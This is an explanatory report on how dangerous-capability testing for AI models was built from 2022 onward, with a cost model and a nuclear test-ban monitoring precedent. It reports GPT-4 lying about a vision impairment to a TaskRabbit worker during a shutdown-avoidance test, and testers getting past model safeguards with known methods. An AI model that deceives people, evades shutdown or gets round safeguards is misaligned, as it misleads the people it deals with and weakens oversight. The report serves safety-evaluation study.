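# Building tests for dangerous AI capabilities before decisions depended on them, and the historical precedents

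## What evaluation capacity is and why it takes years to build

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping to make a biological weapon. Small teams in companies, non-profits and governments began building these tests between 2022 and 2024, when hardly any decisions depended on the results. Decisions began to depend on them in 2025 and 2026. An evaluator also needs people, computers, working relations with AI companies and a legal basis for the work, which can take years to assemble. People working in nuclear arms control, medicine and computer security faced versions of this problem before AI evaluators did.

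In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it held back from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, published its own test results within six days (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). AISI had tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compares the new model with others going back to November 2022. Officials elsewhere in Europe had very little information about the model. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about it, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, though it had not been able to run a test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's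 AI safety apparatus*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing a later Mythos model by September, more than three months after Anthropic first offered access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

Preparation does not explain all of that difference. The agencies on the Continent had no access to the model, so they could not have tested it even with the best test suite. But AISI had partly earned its access. AISI says that it had tested more than 30 advanced models in two years, and that developers kept cooperating because the work was rigorous and reproducible. Companies may also want good relations with the British government.

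### The five components

Evaluation capacity means everything an evaluator needs to produce a trusted result: methods, trained staff, equipment, access to the thing tested, and authority to test it. Lead time is the time it takes to build all this from nothing.

Developing test methods starts with choosing what to look for. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early list of dangerous capabilities for frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the time. It included enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. They conceded that nobody knew where the line for "sufficiently dangerous" lay, and judged that no model then in use had crossed it. They still wanted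 tests because training models on the simple task of predicting the next piece of text produces surprisingly broad abilities, and a dangerous one could appear without anyone planning it.

An evaluator then has to turn a worry into tasks with scores. AISI began its cyber tests by asking a chatbot questions. It then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag", and later to cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model can safely attempt an attack of many steps. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give. On one of its ranges, AISI found that models kept getting further as it let them process more text, up to the highest limit it tried. An evaluator who stops early will therefore report less ability than an attacker who lets the model run longer would find.

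Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) hired slowly even with political backing. In the progress report *AI Safety Institute*, its chair, Hogarth (2024), counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Some months later, nearly a year after Hogarth took the post, AISI had just over 30. It now has more than 100. To reach that number, the British government had to bend its own rules. Farrell describes how it offered technical experts double the normal civil-service salary by booking the cost as research spending, and sped up hiring with a streamlined approval procedure. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, hired its technology specialists on contracts that were renewable each year for at most six years. Its post for a lead scientific adviser opened to applicants in late 2024 and was still empty in April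 2026.

AISI has £66 million a year for equipment and running costs, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has about $15 million this year and less than a third as many staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Even a well-funded, skilled team cannot test a model it has no access to. AISI tests models before their release (pre-deployment access) under voluntary agreements, and no law lets it compel a company to share one. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. British ministers never confirmed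 a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The EU had roughly the opposite problem from Britain, which had expertise but no enforcement power. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that, under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Yet in May, with the Act passed and the AI Office in place, the Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access, The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

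An evaluator can work on several of these components at once, so the lead time depends on the slowest one and on the order in which they must be built. Researchers can hardly refine a method without models to try it on, and a company has little reason to share an unreleased model with a team that has no track record. The first institute, AISI, also had to work out what it was for, and says there was "no playbook". An evaluator can fill in some past results later, as AISI did by including GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model older than the institute, in its comparisons. This is possible only while developers keep old models running. After that, the evaluator can't fill the gaps in the repeated tests that track capabilities over time, which AISI considers essential for governments.

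### Existing, consulted, binding

A test exists once somebody can run it and get a result. Officials or managers consult it when they look at the result while making a decision. It binds someone when a rule set in advance requires them to respond to a given result in a particular way. Such a rule usually contains a threshold, a level of capability at which a stated precaution must be taken.

CAISI shows how far apart these stages can be. Its staff seem to have tested an Anthropic model days before US government restrictions took it offline, but Transformer found little sign that the tests influenced the decision. No one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. AISI's results do get consulted. Two days after the institute published its Mythos findings, the UK government sent business leaders an open letter about the risk and how to respond. But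 AISI neither approves nor bans models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. The Commission's new powers are closer to the binding stage, since it can run its own evaluation and then request corrective measures. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had called for a firm link, arguing that the assessed risk should determine whether a developer releases a model freely, releases it with safeguards or withholds it.

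A result is decision-relevant when a different result would have changed what someone did. An official can read a report carefully and still do what she had already planned. A binding threshold changes nothing if every model falls far below it. Results can also affect decisions without binding anyone. AISI's testers got past the safeguards of a new OpenAI model in about six hours, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, and the institute passes such findings to the developers, who try to fix the problem. If the testers had failed, OpenAI would have had no finding from them to act on.

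Proving that a test result affected a decision is hard, because nobody can see what would have happened if the result had been different. The evidence is usually circumstantial: who had the result, when they had it, and whether their plans changed afterwards.

### A model of the timing

A little arithmetic shows when it is worth building before anyone needs the results. Let L be the lead time in years. Let W be the warning time, the time between the first clear sign that a decision is coming and the date by which someone must make it. Let s be the number of years before that first sign at which the evaluator starts work. The period in which people have to decide without working tests is then

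gap = max(0, L − W − s)

An evaluator who waits for the sign before starting has W years to do L years of work. If L is greater than W, the evaluator is L − W years short, and each year of earlier work reduces that shortfall by a year until none is left.

The warning for a single AI model can be very short. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), a US order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily provide access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. That is enough time to run a test suite but far too little to recruit people who could write one. A new law or treaty usually gives longer notice.

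Starting early costs money, and some of the early work will be obsolete by the time anyone needs it. Call the yearly cost c, the share of early work that survives r, and the expected harm from each year of gap h. An early and a late builder spend about the same once the warning has come, so the extra cost of being early is c × s. The early start is worth only r × s years of progress, and it cannot remove more gap than there was. Early building therefore pays when

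h × min(r × s, L − W) > c × s

This example uses L = 3, W = 0.5 and s = 2.5, with c at £60 million, a little under AISI's budget, and h at £150 million, which is invented. All the numbers are illustrative. Three years may be too long for L, since AISI was about two and a half years old when it tested Mythos Preview and had produced results well before that. Without an early start, the gap is 2.5 years. Starting early costs £150 million whatever happens.

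| Share of early work that survives | Remaining gap (years) | Harm avoided (£m) | Harm avoided minus cost (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 375 | +225 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 225 | +75 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 150 | 0 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 75 | −75 |

With these figures, building early loses money if less than 40% of the work survives, a break-even point equal to c divided by h. As long as some gap remains, this threshold doesn't depend on how early the work starts, so below it, starting a year later only makes the loss smaller. Even if all the work survives, starting more than 2.5 years ahead adds costs without further benefit, and an evaluator who starts more than 6.25 years ahead loses money overall.

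The least reliable number is h, because it combines guesses about how likely the decision is to arise, how much harm people would do by deciding without a test, and how likely they are to act on a test if they have one. Halving that last probability lowers h to £75 million, and building early is then worthwhile only if at least 80% of the work survives.

A single survival rate is also too crude, because people and tools last longer than test questions, which can stop being useful within months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the newest models were scoring close to 100% on the longest tasks in AISI's limited cyber suite. A team that has built one suite can build a harder one, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, according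 to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Early funding is probably better spent on people and tools than on any particular set of questions.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The arithmetic treats c, r and h as known, but whoever decides whether to start early does not know them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to control when it is young, but people then know too little about its harms to justify interfering. By the time the harm is plain, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase Genus and Stirling quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

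Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. *The Social Control of Technology* and later work agree on why the early ignorance is so hard to overcome. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts it, young technologies are still changing, and their effects show only when people build them into products and use them on a large scale.

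Early testing avoids part of this problem, because an evaluator can measure a model's capabilities in a laboratory before the public has access to it. The social consequences can't be measured this way, since they depend on who uses the model and who is defending against it. For instance, AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its Mythos test didn't show whether the model could break into a well-defended system. Testing also doesn't make a technology easier to withdraw. If thousands of businesses already rely on a model, a bad result would alert them to the danger but wouldn't reduce the cost of switching.

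Collingridge had little faith in forecasting. He recommended corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. A standing team of evaluators fits that advice well, because it shortens the time between releasing a dangerous model and discovering the danger. Croy objects that corrigibility also costs money, and that nobody can estimate the cost early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution, because nobody had the foresight or the instruments.

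The objection is sound, and it applies to every invented figure in the example above. But ignorance comes in degrees, as Croy also argues, and people could foresee more about AI in 2023 than about the car in 1908. They could already name the capabilities that worried them, even if they could not say when a model would have them. Genus and Stirling note that when the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, Collingridge favoured options with low fixed costs, because less is lost if the choice turns out wrong. For evaluators, this is a reason to start early and on a small scale.

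Critics of building tests early make three main complaints, each about a term in the arithmetic. Early evaluators may prepare for the wrong target, which lowers r. For example, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that laws based on the amount of computing used to train a model fit badly once developers improve models by letting them reason for longer instead. A weak test may also falsely reassure people into releasing a model they would otherwise have handled with care, which adds to the harm testing was meant to reduce. Finally, nobody may use the results, in which case h is zero and even excellent tests waste money.

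## Building the first AI tests, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI finished training its GPT-4 model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month to look for dangerous behaviour. The *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, reports that there were more than 50, from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. One group with early access was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small American non-profit whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became the independent organisation METR. No law required OpenAI to give these experts access, and the company had published no rule for what it would do if they found dangerous behaviour.

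### The first tests of GPT-4 and Claude

ARC wanted to know whether a model could keep itself running without its makers. Such a model would have to earn money, rent computers, copy itself onto them and cope with obstacles. ARC's researchers call this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. A language model only produces text, so they connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code on a cloud server, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. They told it that its goal was to gain power and become hard to shut down.

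The researchers first asked GPT-4 for plans, then checked whether it could carry out the steps, such as installing an open-source language model on a new server, tricking a particular person into giving up a password, or hiring someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The people it tried to trick were volunteers or ARC staff, and a researcher supervised throughout. When the model failed, the researchers sometimes fixed its mistake and let it continue, to see how close it was to succeeding.

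In the best-known episode, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The exchange showed that GPT-4 could come up with a useful lie, but a researcher was copying the messages between the model and the website, so it provided very little evidence about whether GPT-4 could complete such a task without human help.

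Overall, ARC found that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for these tasks, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. OpenAI released GPT-4 before ARC had done its own fine-tuning or tested the final version, though it conceded that a reliable judgement would require both. METR has since said that it never meant to claim to have audited anything.

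ARC Evals also tested Anthropic's Claude before its wider release, and it published a fuller account of its methods later in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four agents (language models connected to tools that let them act) on 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The team warned that the next generation of models, or existing models after fine-tuning, might do much better. It called the work a pilot study in its announcement, *ARC Evals new report*.

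Thomas Broadley, an engineer on the team, said more bluntly in a talk that the report was weak evidence that GPT-4 could not replicate itself. Broadley had repeated most of the work in a week and thought many experienced programmers could do the same. In Broadley's view, a one-off test was easy to put together but hard to make reproducible. If so, most of the lead time for the 2023 tests went into making sure another team could run them on another model and get comparable results, and little went into inventing them.

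The description of ARC's tests was also an inspiration for Auto-GPT, a program that lets GPT-4 pursue goals with little supervision, according to its creator. ARC Evals acknowledged this unwelcome side effect in *Managing risks of our own work*. It thought someone would soon have built such a program anyway, but it still removed complete transcripts and detailed accounts of its agents' strengths and weaknesses from its report.

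### Deciding what to test for

While ARC was studying one danger in depth, a larger group, including people from ARC, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, drew up a general programme in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper defined "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Its list of nine dangerous capabilities overlaps with the one from Anderljung and colleagues (Anderljung worked on both papers). It adds others, such as political strategy, building new AI systems, and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested.

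Shevlane and colleagues separated what a model can do from what it tends to do. A single success in a laboratory shows that a model can write a working cyberattack, but showing that it would never do so unprompted requires confidence about every setting it might encounter, which they expected to be the hardest part. They therefore suggested a cautious rule of thumb of treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals of its own. Under that rule, capability tests are useful even while nobody knows how to test intentions well.

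They also gave a good reason to distrust a low score. Many months after GPT-3's release, researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. An evaluator who tested it at release would have underestimated it without making any obvious mistake.

Google DeepMind was already building some of these tests. One was a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. In March 2024, Mary Phuong, who led that project, and her colleagues published a wider set of tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself) and self-reasoning (its ability to reason about and modify itself and its surroundings). The team tried them on Google's Gemini 1.0 models and found no strong dangerous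 capabilities, but flagged early warning signs.

### Four kinds of test

By the end of 2024 evaluators had settled on roughly four methods, which UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out.

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. An evaluator can put hundreds of questions to a model automatically, have another model grade the answers using marking schemes written by experts, and check a sample of the grades against those of human graders. In May 2024 AISI published its first results, for four large language models. Several answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. But answering exam questions is very different from completing a laboratory project, and AISI advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

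Agent tasks come closer to real use because the model has to act. AISI relied heavily on capture-the-flag challenges, which a computer can score by checking whether the model found the flag. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which later became CAISI, also relied heavily on them, and used 40 public challenges in late 2024. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports a success rate of 32.5% (13 of 40) for that model and 35% (14 of 40) for OpenAI's o1-preview. The full o1 model scored 45% a month later. If the challenges are a random sample of a larger pool, the standard error on a score of 35% is about 7.5 percentage points, so the suite could barely distinguish the three models.

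In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from a model. OpenAI's red teamers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and in some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours without a loss of accuracy. Many of its answers were still too vague to use, and longer ones contained more errors. The cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at writing attacks on them. Three years later Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview largely because it was good at writing such attacks. Red-teaming can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a question about, but the results depend on who takes part. OpenAI noted that its experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries and leaned towards the concerns of academics and AI companies. Time was another limit,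 and UK AISI could usually try each scenario only once.

A human uplift study tests whether people do better at a harmful task with a model than without it. This is the most direct evidence of the four, but it is slow and expensive to collect.

### One study from start to finish

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an uplift study in enough detail to follow each step.

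The threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how, was a person using GPT-4 to find information about known biological threats. OpenAI did not consider whether a model might help invent new ones. It divided the process into five stages, from idea to release, and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote one research task for each. Every task involved a different biological agent and process, so that no participant would end up with a complete set of instructions.

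OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The internet-only participants were the human baseline. Without them, a good answer from someone using GPT-4 might only show that the information was easy to find online.

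To get the model's best performance, OpenAI trained participants to use it and gave the experts a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. But OpenAI switched off browsing and data analysis for security reasons, and limited each session to five hours. The time limit probably mattered little, since only two people failed to finish.

A virologist scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader also checked them. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, and people with GPT-4 worked no faster.

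OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", and it published the method and results in January 2024 but withheld the tasks and marking schemes. The study was too small to say much more. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

people, where δ is the true difference in average scores and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. Suppose that σ is 2 points, an assumed figure. A difference of 0.88 then requires about 81 people in each group, and one of 0.25 requires about 1,000. OpenAI had 25. A study of that size would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.6 points, so the lack of significance is poor evidence that GPT-4 gave no help.

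It is also unclear why the experts gained more than the students, because the two groups differed both in expertise and in whether their model refused requests. The experts may have known better what to ask, or they may have benefited from a model that didn't refuse.

Even a larger sample would not have shown how much help is too much. OpenAI used a score of 8 out of 10 as its threshold for concern, and more people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, though again the differences were not statistically significant. But OpenAI said it did not know what size of effect would be meaningful, and a company would have had to decide that before basing a release decision on the result.

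### Governments start testing

According to The Indian Express, AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. Sunak announced the institute at a summit at Bletchley Park that November. The US government announced its own institute the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement.

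OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic voluntarily gave AISI access to models in its first year. Ilott and Leung report in *Our First Year* that AISI tested 16 models in its first twelve months. In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed to make their testing compatible, and in August Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to let US AISI test major models before and after release.

A company preparing a release will not wait long for outside testers, so AISI prepared as much as possible before a model arrived, including writing and reviewing the tasks, the scoring rules and even a draft of the report. It planned to begin with automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks including checks and reporting. A worrying result would lead to one or two weeks of closer manual testing, and a large jump in capability would lead to several weeks of testing, including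 full expert red-teaming.

AISI also wanted a version of each model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards and fine-tune the model, and regular talks with the developer's engineers. Companies did not always provide this. AISI tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024. An online commentary, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred from Anthropic's description that the access had been as shallow as possible. It pointed out that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn down or turn off safety filters. If the inference is right, the test may have understated what the model could do.

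The two institutes' first joint exercise tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. They published their results on 19 November. Although the exercise was called joint, each institute ran its own tests, and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that only the American results on biology appeared. METR assessed the model separately, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*.

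With access to bioinformatics software, which analyses biological data such as DNA sequences, the model matched and sometimes outperformed human experts on some research tasks. Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* treats this result and the failure of the safeguards as the alarming findings. US AISI had tried publicly known methods for getting round the safeguards, and most worked. Models other than Claude had similar weaknesses, and AISI had found those in its May 2024 report highly vulnerable to basic versions of the same methods.

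In the second exercise, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. They tested its skills in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development, and compared it with four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. US AISI says OpenAI received the findings before releasing the model.

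Neither test is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release. The institutes may have influenced the companies in private, for instance by pointing out weak safeguards that engineers then fixed. But Anthropic's model had already been on sale for four weeks when the public learned how easily users could get past its safeguards. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI's tests were not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorsed a model as safe.

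### Staff and money

ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would separate from ARC, and took the name METR that December, according to METR's *Updates*. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative of the conference organisation TED, in October 2024. The three organisations have since grown at very different rates.

| Organisation | Began | Staff in 2026 | Money |
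|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | November 2023 | More than 100 | £66 million a year |
| CAISI | November 2023, as US AISI | Less than a third of AISI's | $10 million to $15 million this year |
| METR | 2022, within ARC | 27 technical staff, besides its leaders | $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August |

News reports often compare AISI's £360 million with CAISI's $10 million a year, which exaggerates the gap because £360 million would cover about five and a half years of AISI's present spending. AISI's yearly budget is £66 million, or about $88 million at the exchange rate in The Indian Express's report, which is between six and nine times CAISI's. METR, a charity, has recently raised several times what the American government gives CAISI in a year.

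The American institute also risked losing virtually all its staff in January 2025, because they had been recently hired or transferred and the incoming Trump administration suggested that agencies consider dismissing such employees. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* argued at the time that if the government closed the institute, it would soon have to rebuild the same capability elsewhere. The dismissals did not happen. If they had, the government would have kept the written tests but lost most of the people who knew how to run them.

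Evaluators also have to stay independent of the companies they test. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his shares in Anthropic after joining. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts significant free use of their models.

### What these years left behind

AISI built its Inspect software for its own use and released it in 2024. Inspect sends tasks to a model, connects the model to tools, records what happens and grades the result, so a new team can start by writing tasks. In November 2024 AISI added dozens of ready-made tests, and by then some leading AI developers were using the software too. METR also tried to make its work easier to reuse, and in 2024 it published a standard format for tasks, guidelines on elicitation and an example of a complete testing protocol.

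People working on AI tests moved between organisations or stayed to build better tests. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI when she helped write *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and a year and a half later she was AISI's chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and worked on the pilot study of 12 tasks, became head of AI safety at US AISI in 2024. At least eight of the pilot study's thirteen authors also worked on METR's best-known later measure, the time horizon.

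Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) designed the time horizon to make scores easier to interpret. They timed skilled people on a large collection of computer tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the time a task takes a person and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025, it was about 50 minutes. By running older models on the same tasks, Bloom and colleagues could extend the series back to 2019, and they found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. The pilot study could say only that GPT-4 had failed most of its tasks, which gave no idea how soon a later model would pass them.

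Access improved too, at least for METR, though companies still granted it voluntarily. In early 2023, ARC could not test even the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was about to release to the public. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that by spring 2026 its researchers had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. One researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors its AI agents.

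## Rehearsing the whole system before a treaty: nuclear test detection

The first AI evaluators mostly tried out one test at a time, but seismologists preparing for a ban on nuclear testing rehearsed a whole monitoring system, from the instruments in the ground to the daily list of events that governments would receive. They began in 1976, twenty years before the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), and ran their largest rehearsal while diplomats were still negotiating it.

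### The 1958 conference and the money that followed

In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed that instruments could readily detect explosions in the air and at sea. A deep underground explosion might release nothing at the surface, so it could be detected only by its seismic waves, vibrations in the Earth that earthquakes also produce. The experts had data from only one such test, an American explosion called RAINIER. On that basis they recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 stations on land.

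Later estimates also rested on very little data, and some were badly wrong. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from an explosion of 5 kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of chemical explosive). The true number turned out to be about zero, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the air, in space and under water. They left underground tests legal, partly because people thought seismology could not verify a ban on them. They had also failed to agree on how many inspections to allow on Soviet soil. President Kennedy wanted 8 to 10 a year, and Khrushchev would accept 2 or 3. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades.

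The doubts led to more funding. In 1959 an American panel under Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on improving seismology, which had been getting $0.7 million a year in national support. By 1970 the US government had spent about $450 million on the resulting research programme, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, 2022). The programme paid for about 125 standard stations in more than 60 countries, and the United States later funded a huge installation in Norway, whose operator, NORSAR, became central to the work. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the US government had wanted in 1963. Governments had already made their decision without the capacity they needed, because building it took longer than the warning they had.

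### Detecting, locating and identifying an explosion

The ground is never still, and a station can detect a small explosion only if its waves stand out from this background noise. An array, a group of linked instruments spread over a few kilometres or more, can help. If seismologists add up the recordings of n instruments, with small delays so that the signals line up, the signal becomes n times larger, while noise that is unrelated between instruments grows only by about √n. With 25 instruments, as in the NORESS array that NORSAR opened in 1985, the signal in theory stands out about five times more clearly than with one.

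To locate an event, seismologists use the P wave, the fastest seismic wave, which reaches the nearest stations first. They look for the place, depth and moment that best fit

arrival time at a station = time of the event + travel time to that station

Seismologists have to work out an event's latitude, longitude, depth and time, so they need at least four arrival times unless an array also gives them a direction. They must first work out which signals belong to the same event, since about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as RAINIER's. Travel times also depend on the rock the waves pass through. In 1961 American scientists set off a 3-kiloton device about 350 metres under New Mexico. The seismic data placed it about 130 kilometres down, a depth at which it would have been mistaken for an earthquake.

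Depth is one way to distinguish an earthquake from an explosion, because many earthquakes start deeper than anyone can drill. Another is the direction the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the first movement should be upwards at every station, while an earthquake should produce a downward movement at some of them. But noise can hide the first movement of a weak event. Seismic waves also cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. Investigators need radioactive material, such as xenon gas that has leaked from the site, to determine that.

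The size below which a network misses an explosion depends on where it happens. Seismologists relate an event's magnitude, m, to the explosive yield in kilotons, Y, by

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where a and b vary with the rock. Richards and Zavales give a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for the American test site in Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for part of the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A network that detected nothing below magnitude 4.75 would therefore miss explosions of up to about 10 kilotons in Nevada, but only up to 2.5 kilotons in Kazakhstan. A country might also muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity. An American physicist calculated in 1959 that this could weaken the signal as much as 300 times, though Berkner's panel thought it would probably make the explosion look only ten times smaller.

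Sometimes a network records an explosion but its analysts miss it. In September 1979, Soviet scientists set off a nuclear explosion of a third of a kiloton beside a Ukrainian coal mine. NORSAR's automatic detector picked it up from 2,200 kilometres away but placed it nearly 500 kilometres from the mine, and an analyst left it out of the published list because the signal was poor. NORSAR's scientists found the signal in their archive after a Russian newspaper revealed the explosion in 1992.

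### The Group of Scientific Experts

Experts still met occasionally in Geneva after 1958. Console (2025), an Italian seismologist who attended a 1973 meeting, recounts in *The GSE Story* that two young Swedish researchers there, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided afterwards that such meetings would never lead to anything concrete. Sweden proposed a standing group. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, which had members from both sides of the Cold War, set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international seismic monitoring system. For political reasons the group could not work on other ways of detecting tests, and all its members had to agree on every report and procedure.

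In March 1978 the group presented its basic design, which had more than 50 stations around the world, a system for exchanging data, and international centres to process it. Stations would routinely send short messages giving the time, strength and frequency of each signal. They would send a full recording of the ground's movement, known as a waveform, only on request for events of particular interest, because it contained far more data.

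The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were holding their own talks on a complete ban at the time. Those talks ended without a treaty, and the group carried on. Nearly all the equipment it had in mind in 1978 became obsolete, but the later treaty kept the three-part design.

### The three technical tests

After small trials of the communication links, the group ran three worldwide tests, GSETT-1, GSETT-2 and GSETT-3. The participants worked mainly on natural earthquakes, which gave them plenty of practice at detecting and locating events.

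| | GSETT-1 | GSETT-2 | GSETT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October to December 1984 | April to June 1991 | January 1995 to February 2000 |
| Stations | 75 in 37 countries | 60 in 34 countries | 127 in 45 countries by January 1996 |
| Data | Short messages | Short messages and selected waveforms | Continuous waveforms from the main stations |
| Data centres | 3 | 4 | 1 |

In the first test, countries sent their measurements by telex over the network that carries the world's weather reports. It worked well enough to be useful but showed that they needed better equipment and more uniform procedures. The next step was to exchange waveforms, so that a data centre could examine the original recordings instead of relying on someone else's reading. The Soviet Union and its allies had preferred to move slowly. But in July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, the Soviet ambassador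 also proposed exchanging waveforms, and by 1989 the group had redesigned its system around digital data.

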